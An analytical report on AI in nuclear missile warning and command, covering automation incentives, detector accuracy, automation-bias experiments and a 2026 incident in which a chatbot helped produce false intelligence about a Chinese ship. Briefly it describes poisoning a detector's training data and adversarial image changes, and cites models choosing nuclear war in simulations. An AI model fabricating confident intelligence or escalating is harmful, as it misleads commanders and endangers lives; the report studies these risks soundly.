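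North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November. The changes strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). In May, *Launch to Whom?* (IBTimes UK) reported automatic retaliation as a new requirement, but the wording it quoted is nearly the same as in the 2022 law, so the report is weak evidence of a change in policy.

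### Why a fragile arsenal might encourage automation

Automation could let a country respond faster, or retaliate after its leaders have died. A country with a fragile arsenal has more to lose from a missed attack, so Horowitz and colleagues expect it to accept a greater risk of machine error.

A country with a small arsenal and only minutes of warning might automate its warning system, let software choose targets, or let it launch weapons under certain conditions. Horowitz and colleagues add that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. That motive could apply to North Korea even if its missiles were safe from attack.

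The argument is plausible but largely untested. Its best historical example is Perimetr, which only partly automated retaliation. The Soviet Union also had a very large arsenal, although its leaders did fear losing command of its forces. Kristensen and Korda say analysts assume that nuclear forces now use AI mainly for support, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators.

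Fragile states also have reasons not to automate launch decisions. A computer cannot quickly launch a missile whose warhead is in storage, and a country with few sensors would have little reliable data to give the computer. A ruler who insists on personal control may also be reluctant to let software decide.

A government might still automate its forces to make its threats more believable. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to show that they cannot swerve. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software is hard to display to an enemy. A country might therefore give up its flexibility without convincing anyone that it had.

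### Testing automated threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automated nuclear threats are more persuasive. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces.

All participants first read a version in which the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one or both of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. In one threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons and said whether they would support crossing the line anyway.

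The second study used the same design as the first but dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third tested the second study's wording on Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read both explicit threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Participants | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Estimated risk of accidental use |
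|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first study, making the threat explicit rather than vague also raised the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, from 35% to 56%. It reduced support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%.

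The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at roughly 39% whether Putin or a computer controlled the weapons, yet they were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a computer was in control, MPs may have been less certain of their estimates or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

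These results suggest that automation might give a government some extra power to coerce its enemies, but the effect on MPs was small. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed the practical difficulty of proving it. Because the threat came from Russia, the experiments provide little evidence about whether a country with a small arsenal would want such a system. Its owner would also run a serious risk, because a false alarm from the sensors could start a nuclear war without any officer having a chance to question it.

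### Other ways to protect a small arsenal

A government can make its weapons harder to destroy or make sure someone can still order retaliation, without automating anything. Each method reduces the danger of a missed attack but can lead to a different mistake.

| Method | What it protects against | Mistake it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Moving launchers out of their bases | An attack on known bases | The enemy takes the movement for preparations to strike |
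| Hiding nuclear launchers or mixing them with conventional ones | An enemy that tries to find and destroy the nuclear weapons | The enemy attacks a nuclear launcher that it thinks is conventional |
| Giving lower commanders authority to launch | The death or isolation of the leader | A commander with little information acts on a false alarm |
| Putting weapons on submarines | An attack on forces on land | A crew takes a loss of contact for evidence of an attack |

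Moving launchers takes longer than a short-range missile's flight, so a government has to start moving them on strategic warning, before any missile is launched. Doing so on a false alarm, like starting bomber engines, does little harm in peacetime but could provoke the enemy in a crisis. India is better placed than Pakistan to notice such movements, so Pakistan has more reason than India to worry about how the other side would interpret them.

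North Korea gains some protection from having many more missiles than nuclear warheads. Acton compares this to a shell game, although it is unclear whether North Korea planned it that way. In a war, the United States would struggle to tell which missiles were nuclear, making the arsenal harder to destroy. But if American forces attacked missiles they thought were conventional, they could destroy nuclear weapons by mistake and convince Kim that he was about to lose the rest.

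Pakistan could face a similar problem at sea. It plans to put a cruise missile on its diesel-electric submarines, and its officials have implied that the missile could carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. These submarines would be harder to find than launchers on land, but an Indian crew that sank one in a conventional war might not know it had destroyed part of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

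## Machine learning in launch detection

Software was already separating missile launches from harmless heat in the 1970s, and in 1983 Soviet software mistook sunlight for missiles. In those systems, programmers wrote the rules for what counted as a launch. With machine learning, the form of AI most relevant to missile warning, a computer derives the rules from examples. The resulting detector may be much better at distinguishing a missile from a cloud, but even its designers may be unable to explain why it raised a particular alarm.

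### What is publicly known

Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command. Outsiders have to infer this from plans, contracts and research papers.

Most of this evidence is American. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that current warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile.

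In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system that would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the system should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert would include a confidence score and could go either to an analyst or straight to other machines. The request concerns missile defence, where commanders must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors, and does not mention nuclear retaliation. But much of the same satellite network serves both purposes, so software built for one could easily be used for the other.

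Hays (2026) reports in *On the Precipice* that General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Congress had already adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Saltini and colleagues infer from statements like Cotton's that American warning systems will use AI to merge sensor data and reduce false positives. Their inference is reasonable, but no public document confirms it.

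The evidence about other countries is thinner. Chinese engineers have published research on using machine learning to merge sensor data, but this research does not show what the Chinese military has installed. The unconfirmed report about AI in Russia concerns Perimetr, the back-up system for sending launch orders, not the satellites or radars. For India, Pakistan and North Korea, there is little beyond analysts' general assumption that nuclear forces use AI mainly for tasks such as maintenance and training.

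Several governments have promised to keep humans in control. Britain's promise, as quoted by Lin, covers "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. The American and French promises go further and cover actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out, which seem to include missile warning. None of the promises specifies what the human has to do, so an officer who approved every computer assessment without checking it might still count as a human in the loop.

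### How a detector turns heat into a score

A distant missile plume may fill only a few pixels of an infrared image. Older programs detect spots brighter than their surroundings, or estimate the background and subtract it. In *PICANet*, a paper introducing a detector of that name, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write that these older programs need no training but are sensitive to their settings and perform poorly against complicated backgrounds.

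PICANet is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers. The larger version has about 6.3 million of these numbers. During training, the network receives images in which every pixel is labelled as target or background, and it gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1. A formula called a loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the computer changes the adjustable numbers to reduce that difference. The designers then choose a cut-off, such as 0.5, above which a pixel counts as a detection.

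The loss function matters because targets are so small. If a target covers 20 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 image, a network that labelled everything as background would label about 99.97% of the pixels correctly but detect nothing. One remedy is to reward overlap between the predicted target and the real one. Liu and colleagues combine a penalty for each wrong pixel with a penalty for poor overlap. During training, they lower the weight on individual pixels from 15 to 6 and raise the weight on overlap from 10 to 50, so that the network first learns the target's rough location and then its outline.

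Designers can also make a missed target more costly than a false one. Suppose a network is trained with the standard logarithmic penalty, except that errors on target pixels count *w* times as much as errors on background. If the true chance that a pixel contains a target is *p*, the score with the lowest expected penalty is:

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

When *w* is 1, a pixel with a 1% chance of containing a target gets a score of 0.01. When *w* is 99, the same evidence gives the pixel a score of 0.5, which reaches the cut-off.

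With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags any pixel for which *p* is above 1/(1 + *w*). This is the same as the earlier rule for launching, with *w* in place of *M*/*F*. A government that particularly feared missed attacks could therefore build that priority into its detectors years before a crisis. An officer who saw only a score of 0.5 might take it to mean an even chance of a missile.

Lowering the cut-off has the same effect as raising *w*. Researchers show the trade-off by plotting the share of targets detected against the share of false alarms at every possible cut-off, as *DCCS-Det* (2026) does for another infrared detector. Changing the cut-off only moves a detector along its curve. A better detector has a higher curve, which makes it possible to reduce missed targets and false alarms at the same time.

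### How accurate published detectors are

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of PICANet against 19 other methods on public collections of infrared images. The table shows results for five of the detectors on two collections. One contains 1,327 synthetic images and the other 1,000 real ones, according to *Na-IRSTD* (2026). False alarms are wrongly flagged pixels, apparently counted per million, the scale used in *DCCS-Det*.

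| Detector | Targets detected, synthetic images | False pixels per million, synthetic images | Targets detected, real images | False pixels per million, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-hat (older filter) | 91.4% | 771 | 69.5% | 102 |
| PSTNN (older method) | 78.5% | 36.5 | 68.7% | 83.5 |
| ALCNet (learned) | 97.9% | 18.2 | 85.9% | 13.0 |
| L-RPCANet (learned) | 99.2% | 1.4 | 93.9% | 43.9 |
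| PICANet, larger version (learned) | 99.2% | 1.3 | 94.6% | 23.4 |

All three learned detectors beat both older methods on both kinds of error. The choice among the learned detectors depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. On the real images, ALCNet flagged just over half as many false pixels as PICANet, but it missed 14% of the targets, while PICANet missed 5%.

PICANet also missed about seven times as large a share of the targets in real images as in synthetic ones, and it flagged 18 times as many false pixels. The two sets of images differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of simulation alone, but it is a reason to distrust accuracy figures that come only from simulated data.

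Averages can also hide failures in particular scenes. In the same comparison, a detector called UIUNet had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than PICANet on the real images. But *FSGNet* (2026) found that UIUNet produced many false alarms when targets were faint, even though learned detectors generally produced far fewer than older methods. A distant launch seen through cloud might be such a target.

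None of these results comes from a nuclear warning satellite. Each detector analyzed single images and was trained and tested on images from the same collection. The results are good evidence that machine learning can improve the detection of small warm objects, but they don't establish how often a working warning system would be wrong.

### A million pixels, once a second

Even a very low error rate can produce a huge number of false detections. Suppose a satellite sensor has one million pixels and software judges each pixel once a second, making 86.4 billion judgements a day. If it wrongly flags one pixel in a million, it makes 86,400 false detections a day, or one every second. At PICANet's false-detection rate on real images, it would make about 2 million a day. False pixels tend to occur in clumps, so there would be fewer separate false objects, but still far too many for people to examine.

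A simple solution, similar to the repeated scans in the Chinese paper of 2021, is to require three successive detections. If errors are random and independent, the chance that a pixel is wrongly flagged three times in a row is one in a million, cubed, which across the whole sensor would happen about once in 32,000 years. A missile moves, however, so the software must also accept detections in neighbouring pixels. If each new detection can be in the same pixel as the last or any of the eight around it, there are 81 possible paths over three images, and a random false track appears about once in 390 years.

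This rule adds very little to the risk of missing an attack. With a 95% chance of detecting a missile in each image, the chance of three detections in the first three images is only about 86%. But a missile's motors burn for minutes, so the software would have many more opportunities to detect it, and the rule would usually cause only a few seconds' delay.

The rule works much less well against errors that last. If one in every 1,000 false detections came from a glint of sunlight that stayed in view for three seconds, about 86 a day would pass the test. Waiting for 30 seconds would remove brief glints but use more of the warning time, and sunlight on high cloud can last longer than 30 seconds. In 1983, more images from the same satellite would only have led the Soviet computer to repeat its mistake.

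To reject a lasting glint, software has to distinguish it from a missile, for example by how it moves or how its brightness changes. Machine learning could be very good at this if the training data included similar glints. Otherwise, the remedy is to view the same place from a different angle with a second satellite, as the Soviet Union did after 1983.

### How AI could cause more false alarms

Software that finds individual plumes can learn from many real launches, because countries test missiles, put satellites into orbit and, in recent wars, have fired many conventional missiles. Software that judges whether a pattern of launches is a nuclear attack has to learn from simulations, because nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Those simulations would contain their designers' guesses about an enemy's plans. Petrov relied on a guess of this kind, and knew it was a guess, when he decided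 that five missiles were too few for a real attack.

Software trained on simulated attacks might also be most certain of an attack when someone feeds it a simulation by mistake. Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the false attack of November 1979 to be real, because recognising the error required someone to look beyond the data. This is persuasive if the system had received only the corrupted data on NORAD's screens. But officers that day also had direct links to the sensors, and software with the same links could have found that the sensors contradicted the screens, possibly within a second. Access to independent data would have mattered more than the use of machine learning.

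Unfamiliar conditions are a more general problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that detectors that rely on assumptions about physics may miss targets or leave false ones when those assumptions fail. A few years of images used to train a neural network might not include a rare alignment of satellite, cloud and Sun. The same weakness could cause a missed attack if an enemy used a new kind of missile whose plume or path was unlike any in the training data. Filters meant to remove false tracks, like the one Northrop was developing, could then discard a real missile's track because its speed or altitude looked wrong.

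A network's score can also look more certain than it should. Suppose half the training examples were missiles. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.99 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of only 99. That is about the same as for the single hypothetical sensor described earlier, whose alarms on a quiet day were nearly always false. Engineers can correct for a known base rate, but nobody knows the base rate of nuclear attacks, and it changes in a crisis. Officers can therefore learn little from an alert's confidence score unless they know what mixture of events it assumes.

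Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that false positives could be especially dangerous because people struggle to explain how neural networks reach decisions. An officer who sees only a combined score, without the kind of picture that helped Petrov, might not be able to tell that the alarm depended on a single bright cloud.

An enemy might also deceive a detector. Small, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even if a person would not notice them. Changing the heat that reaches a satellite is much harder than editing a digital image, but an intruder in the warning network might be able to alter the data directly. Someone who could influence the training data might teach the detector to ignore a particular pattern.

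A country planning an attack would usually want to hide its missiles, because a false alarm might lead its target to launch first. It would have reason to create false alarms only if it wanted officers to stop trusting the system before the attack. A third country or a terrorist group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would have reason to create a false alarm that officers believed. Deception could therefore increase either missed attacks or false alarms, depending on who was responsible.

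Faster software could also create pressure to act faster. In Blair's timetable, warning teams take about three minutes to turn the first satellite signal into an assessment. If AI did this in five seconds and staff could reach the president sooner, the president might have almost ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But radars would detect the missile no earlier, because it must first rise above their horizon. The president would spend more of that time with infrared evidence alone, and advisers might ask for a decision before the radars could confirm or contradict that evidence.

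The danger grows if both sides use such systems. One country's software might detect that the other had moved its bombers and recommend a precaution. The other country's software could then classify this precaution as a sign of attack. Schelling described the same cycle between nervous people, but software could complete several rounds before either government had discussed the first.

The first step might be non-nuclear. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, their loss could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Lin also considers AI that helps find submarines. It would make a secure arsenal more vulnerable, which would increase *M* and so lower the threshold for launching, even if the warning sensors worked as before.

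### How AI could make both errors rarer

The best argument for AI in missile warning is that many past false alarms came from failures to distinguish harmless events from attacks. Soviet software could not tell reflected sunlight from a missile's plume, and in March 1980 NORAD's computers could not predict where a real missile would land. A system that told harmless events and attacks apart more accurately would raise fewer false alarms without missing more attacks.

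The PICANet experiments show that this kind of improvement is possible. Liu and colleagues added components to a standard network to represent physical features of a small target, such as the way its heat fades evenly in every direction from the centre. They tested the network with and without these components on the same images.

| Images | Version | Targets missed | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|---|
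| Synthetic | Without the added components | 11.7% | 18.7 |
| Synthetic | With them | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| Real | Without the added components | 13.6% | 60.4 |
| Real | With them | 5.4% | 23.4 |

Changing the cut-off could not have reduced both errors at once. The new version was better at distinguishing targets from background, at least in images like those used for training.

AI might also help analysts, who Agahi points out may be unable to process satellite, radar and intelligence reports quickly enough in a crisis. Software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, so that officers could concentrate on detections that were harder to explain. It could also look for odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor. These checks would need to cover communications equipment too, because a chip in that equipment sent false missile counts in June 1980 while the sensors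 were working properly.

Earlier detection would be most valuable against submarine-launched missiles. Marsh thought a president might have at most two and a half minutes in such an attack, so software that shortened assessment by two minutes would nearly double that time. In an ICBM attack, the same two minutes would matter less, but they could still let a president consult more people or wait longer for radar.

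Better warning could also make leaders calmer before an attack. A government confident of detecting a real launch would have less reason to treat a failed sensor or a blood drive as evidence of war. It could require more evidence before concluding that an attack was under way, because waiting would carry less risk of missing one.

All these benefits depend on how governments use the improvement. A country could use a better detector to have far fewer false alarms at the same miss rate, or to detect fainter missiles with as many false alarms as before. Richter and Tom worry that Chinese optimism about AI's ability to recognise false alarms may weaken the case for requiring two sensors to agree. If a country dropped an independent check because its detector had become more accurate, the whole system could become less reliable.

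### Would people question the machine?

Human control protects against a mistaken alarm only if people are willing and able to reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to doubt it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

People have died both when operators relied too much on automation and when they rejected its correct output. In 2003, failures in the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents in which it shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). An organisational habit of relying on the system's automatic settings also contributed. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification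 of it as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on the problem, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been thoroughly tested.

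Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge of AI and experience using it, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. People who had done well in the practice rounds also relied on AI less, changing their answers 18% of the time after a perfect score and over 25% of the time after getting every practice round wrong.

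These rates measure reliance on advice, which is not necessarily automation bias, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people got better at rejecting bad advice or that they began to ignore good advice.

In a follow-up study that examined mistakes directly, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Except for the practice scores, the table covers the easier rounds, where a participant could work out the right answer without help.

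| | Cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They had more experience of AI, but they were also much better at identifying aircraft, while the public's practice score was close to chance. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but this cannot show which part of their training, if any, was responsible. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the source of advice had been thoroughly tested.

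The researchers interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the figure of about 45% probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. The number of rounds counted is about what one would expect if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice and there was no reason to switch.

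Other military experiments have found more scepticism than blind trust. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They were reluctant to follow its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. They were less reluctant when given an explanation of how the system had reached its conclusion. Explanations like these help when the system is right, but a convincing one could also make officers more likely to believe a false alarm.

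*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in high-level decisions. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise and left people some control. The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, but its result raises some concern about missile warning. These officers might be most willing to trust AI in a warning system, because the system itself kills nobody and leaves the decision to a president.

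Missile warning differs from these experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken automation bias. The stakes are far higher, which should make officers more careful. But an officer might also use a reliable system for years without seeing it make a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A nearly perfect detector could therefore leave its operators badly prepared for its rare mistakes.

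The cadet study also tested only what happens when a machine gives bad advice, not whether people notice a problem when it gives no alert. Automation bias would contribute to a missed attack in the second situation. For example, an officer whose software had classified a faint track as harmless might never look at the original image.

If the cadets' rate applied to missile warning, an officer would accept about one in 12 false alarms from the software. Three officers who judged independently would all accept only about one in 1,750. But if all three saw the same score, their errors would not be independent, and the second and third officers might add very little protection.

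### Which way the balance would move

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself. This is only partly right for launch detection, because a detector that cannot distinguish sunlight from a plume will cause trouble however well an organisation trains its officers, and machine learning has clearly improved detectors of this kind. The argument is much stronger for the later decision about whether a set of launches is an attack. No one can test that judgement on real examples, so people's willingness to challenge the answer matters more.

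AI is most likely to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks if it filters individual detections, trains on real launches and lets officers inspect each sensor separately. The American software for removing false missile tracks comes close to this design. A system that merges every sensor and intelligence report into one assessment is more likely to increase the danger of a false alarm, especially if it replaces a rule that two independent sensors must agree. It might still detect more real attacks, which could make it attractive to a country with a vulnerable arsenal.

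Podvig's warning about improving Russia's satellites also applies to AI, because officers' trust in a new detector could grow faster than its accuracy. The danger would be greatest just after a successful upgrade, when officers had seen the detector perform well but had not yet discovered its weaknesses.

A government's choice of cut-off could outweigh all these improvements. In a crisis, commanders who feared a surprise attack might lower the cut-off across a warning network by changing one setting. Inspectors would find a cut-off stored in software even harder to check than the thresholds Schelling had in mind, and a rival that had studied the system in peacetime could not tell that it had become more sensitive.

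## The 2026 report on a Chinese ship: a false alarm made with a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had written it with a chatbot's help, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

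The 2026 report was an intelligence error, not a missile warning. No sensor detected a launch, and nobody reported an attack on the United States. But analysts also produce strategic warning by drawing conclusions from documents and intercepted messages and sending them to people who may act on them. If the chatbot had wrongly indicated that China was taking warheads out of storage, the analyst would have sent a false warning of a possible nuclear attack.

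### What CNN's sources said

The analyst began with intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to the CNN story, reposted by nuclear-news (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

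Some details have much better support than others.

| Detail | Support in the CNN story |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Chatbots had made similar errors elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
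| What the cargo really was | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unclear |

All the sources are anonymous, and the four who agree may not be independent, since some may have heard the story from the same colleague. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch responded to CNN. On 2 October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the story as "independently unverified". In China's state-run *Global Times*, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted academics but no officials.

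The plan to intercept the ship is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that it nearly caused a war is one person's judgement. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a boarding to escalate into a fight, then a war, then a nuclear war. CNN's story does not mention any change in either country's nuclear forces.

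Checking the report first would probably have carried very little risk. A cargo ship covers about 30 km in an hour, so unless this one was about to reach port, officials could have spent a day checking the manifest and still intercepted it, whereas a president facing incoming missiles would have minutes. In the decision rule, *M* was close to zero, yet aircraft were in the air before anyone found out how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

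### Why the report was convincing

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a plausible next piece of text, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. The infrared detectors described earlier at least attach a number to each detection, though officers may misread it. A chatbot can add "probably" or "with high confidence", but it generates those words the same way as the rest of the sentence, so they may not reflect how often it is right.

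Good writing used to be weak evidence of careful work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of intelligence reports are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are well written. Good writing then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a well-written report has a 92% chance of being sound. If chatbots make every report well written, the ratio falls to 1 and a well-written report has only an 80% chance of being sound. Readers who still treat good writing as evidence of careful work will be overconfident, even if analysts make no more mistakes than before.

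The standard format probably had a similar effect, because officers are used to trusting reports written that way. NORAD's test messages caused a comparable problem in June 1980 because they looked like real attack warnings.

Readers of a finished report also have difficulty telling where each claim came from. The chatbot had merged public information with secret intercepts, so a reader who saw only the conclusion could not know which part to doubt. Chinese sensor fusion creates the same problem, although a fused score at least comes from a fixed set of sensors. KGB headquarters also had this problem when the London station passed on British news as secret intelligence.

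Such details quickly disappeared from coverage of this incident, even when people wrote it. Two days after CNN attributed the phrase "almost started a war" to one source, Feng attributed it to CNN's "sources". Slashdot's headline dated the incident to "last month" instead of the spring.

If two analysts ask the same chatbot about the same ship, they may get the same wrong answer, and a commander who receives both reports may think that one confirms the other. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial products, which would make shared errors more likely. Other officials described a mix of systems of varying quality, with no common standard for verifying their output. That variety should make shared errors less common, but only if somebody compares the systems' answers.

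A chatbot's mistake is dangerous for missile warning because commanders combine intelligence with sensor data. Blair says NORAD counted intelligence as equal to a sensor. If commanders did that, a chatbot's mistake and a glint of sunlight could together produce a high-confidence warning.

### More alarms than anyone can check

Chatbots make it much faster to write an alarming report, but someone still has to check it by finding and reading the original documents. Suppose an office can check ten reports a day and receives ten, of which 1 in 20 is false. If chatbots raise the number received to 50 and the error rate stays the same, 40 reports a day go unchecked, and on average two of those are false. Commanders can then either act on unchecked reports and respond to more false alarms, or ignore them and miss four-fifths of the true ones.

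American policy is likely to increase the volume of AI-assisted work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for giving the department's three million personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. Several officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to report faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically.

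Automation bias makes the lack of checking worse. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, and may rely on an answer even when they know it is wrong (Defense One, 2026). The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

AI could also make checking take less work. A program could compare each claim in a report with the document it cites and flag any mismatches. This would work better for simple facts, such as the items on a manifest, than for judgements about what another government intends. The checking program would also need to make different kinds of errors from the program that wrote the report.

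### Forged images and messages

The ship report was an honest mistake, but someone who forges a report can choose when to release it. They would probably choose a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe in an attack.

Forgers can also produce several pieces of evidence that appear to confirm one another. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, and a government receives a satellite photograph, an intercepted message and a witness's video, each five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the three are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 125 and the chance of an attack rises to 56%. If one forger could have made all three as easily as one, the combined ratio is only about 5 and the chance is about 5%. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) lists these kinds of forgery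 and warns that they overload analysts and shorten leaders' time to decide.

Singer (2026) writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that heads of state have already fallen for AI-generated images, with American and Pakistani leaders reacting to them and spreading them online. Ordering a strike is a much more serious step than reacting to a picture on social media. The United States could also check a forged photograph of a missile base against its own satellite images. Pakistan already has trouble finding Indian missiles once they disperse, so it would have less to compare the photograph with.

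Forgeries can also lead to a missed attack, because people who have seen many fakes may dismiss a genuine warning. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu in August 2026 that people using simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). Bradley was worried about adversaries, but a few weeks later CNN reported that an analyst at the same command had sent out false intelligence with no adversary involved.

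### The argument about overloaded leaders

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on "psychic numbing", the tendency to feel less for each victim as their number grows.

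Numbing lowers the launch threshold by making the loss from a mistaken launch seem smaller than it is. With the earlier figures for a fragile arsenal, a leader who felt only half the true weight of *F* would have a threshold of 0.45 instead of 0.63, even though the evidence and the real loss were the same.

Biases of this kind have some experimental support. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which numbing and related biases increased support for nuclear strikes. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary wars, so the results don't show how a president would behave. Biases like these also don't depend on AI.

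Overload is easier to connect with AI. Under Blair's timetable, a president has about seven minutes to deliberate, so if each report takes a minute to explain, seven reports fill the time. Even accurate reports could then leave no time for the one that mattered. *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* treats falsehoods, true but misleading information, and distraction as parts of the same problem.

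The ship incident supports only part of this argument. AI helped people reach a false conclusion quickly and act on it. But overload does not seem to have been the cause, since a single report was enough to start the operation. There is also no sign of an escalating cycle, because China is not known to have reacted at the time.

### The case that people are the danger

Singer, who writes about war and technology, published his essay in AI Frontiers in June 2026. It came out before both the CNN story and Slovic and Lin's article, but it contains the best reply to the fear that AI will start a nuclear war.

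Singer argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There are no data from real nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. An American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Leaders also trust their own judgement too much to hand over so important a choice. Armed forces have little need for AI here, since most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance. In a King's College London study, language models chose nuclear war 95% of the time. For the reasons above, Singer thinks such simulations test a role that nobody intends to give the models.

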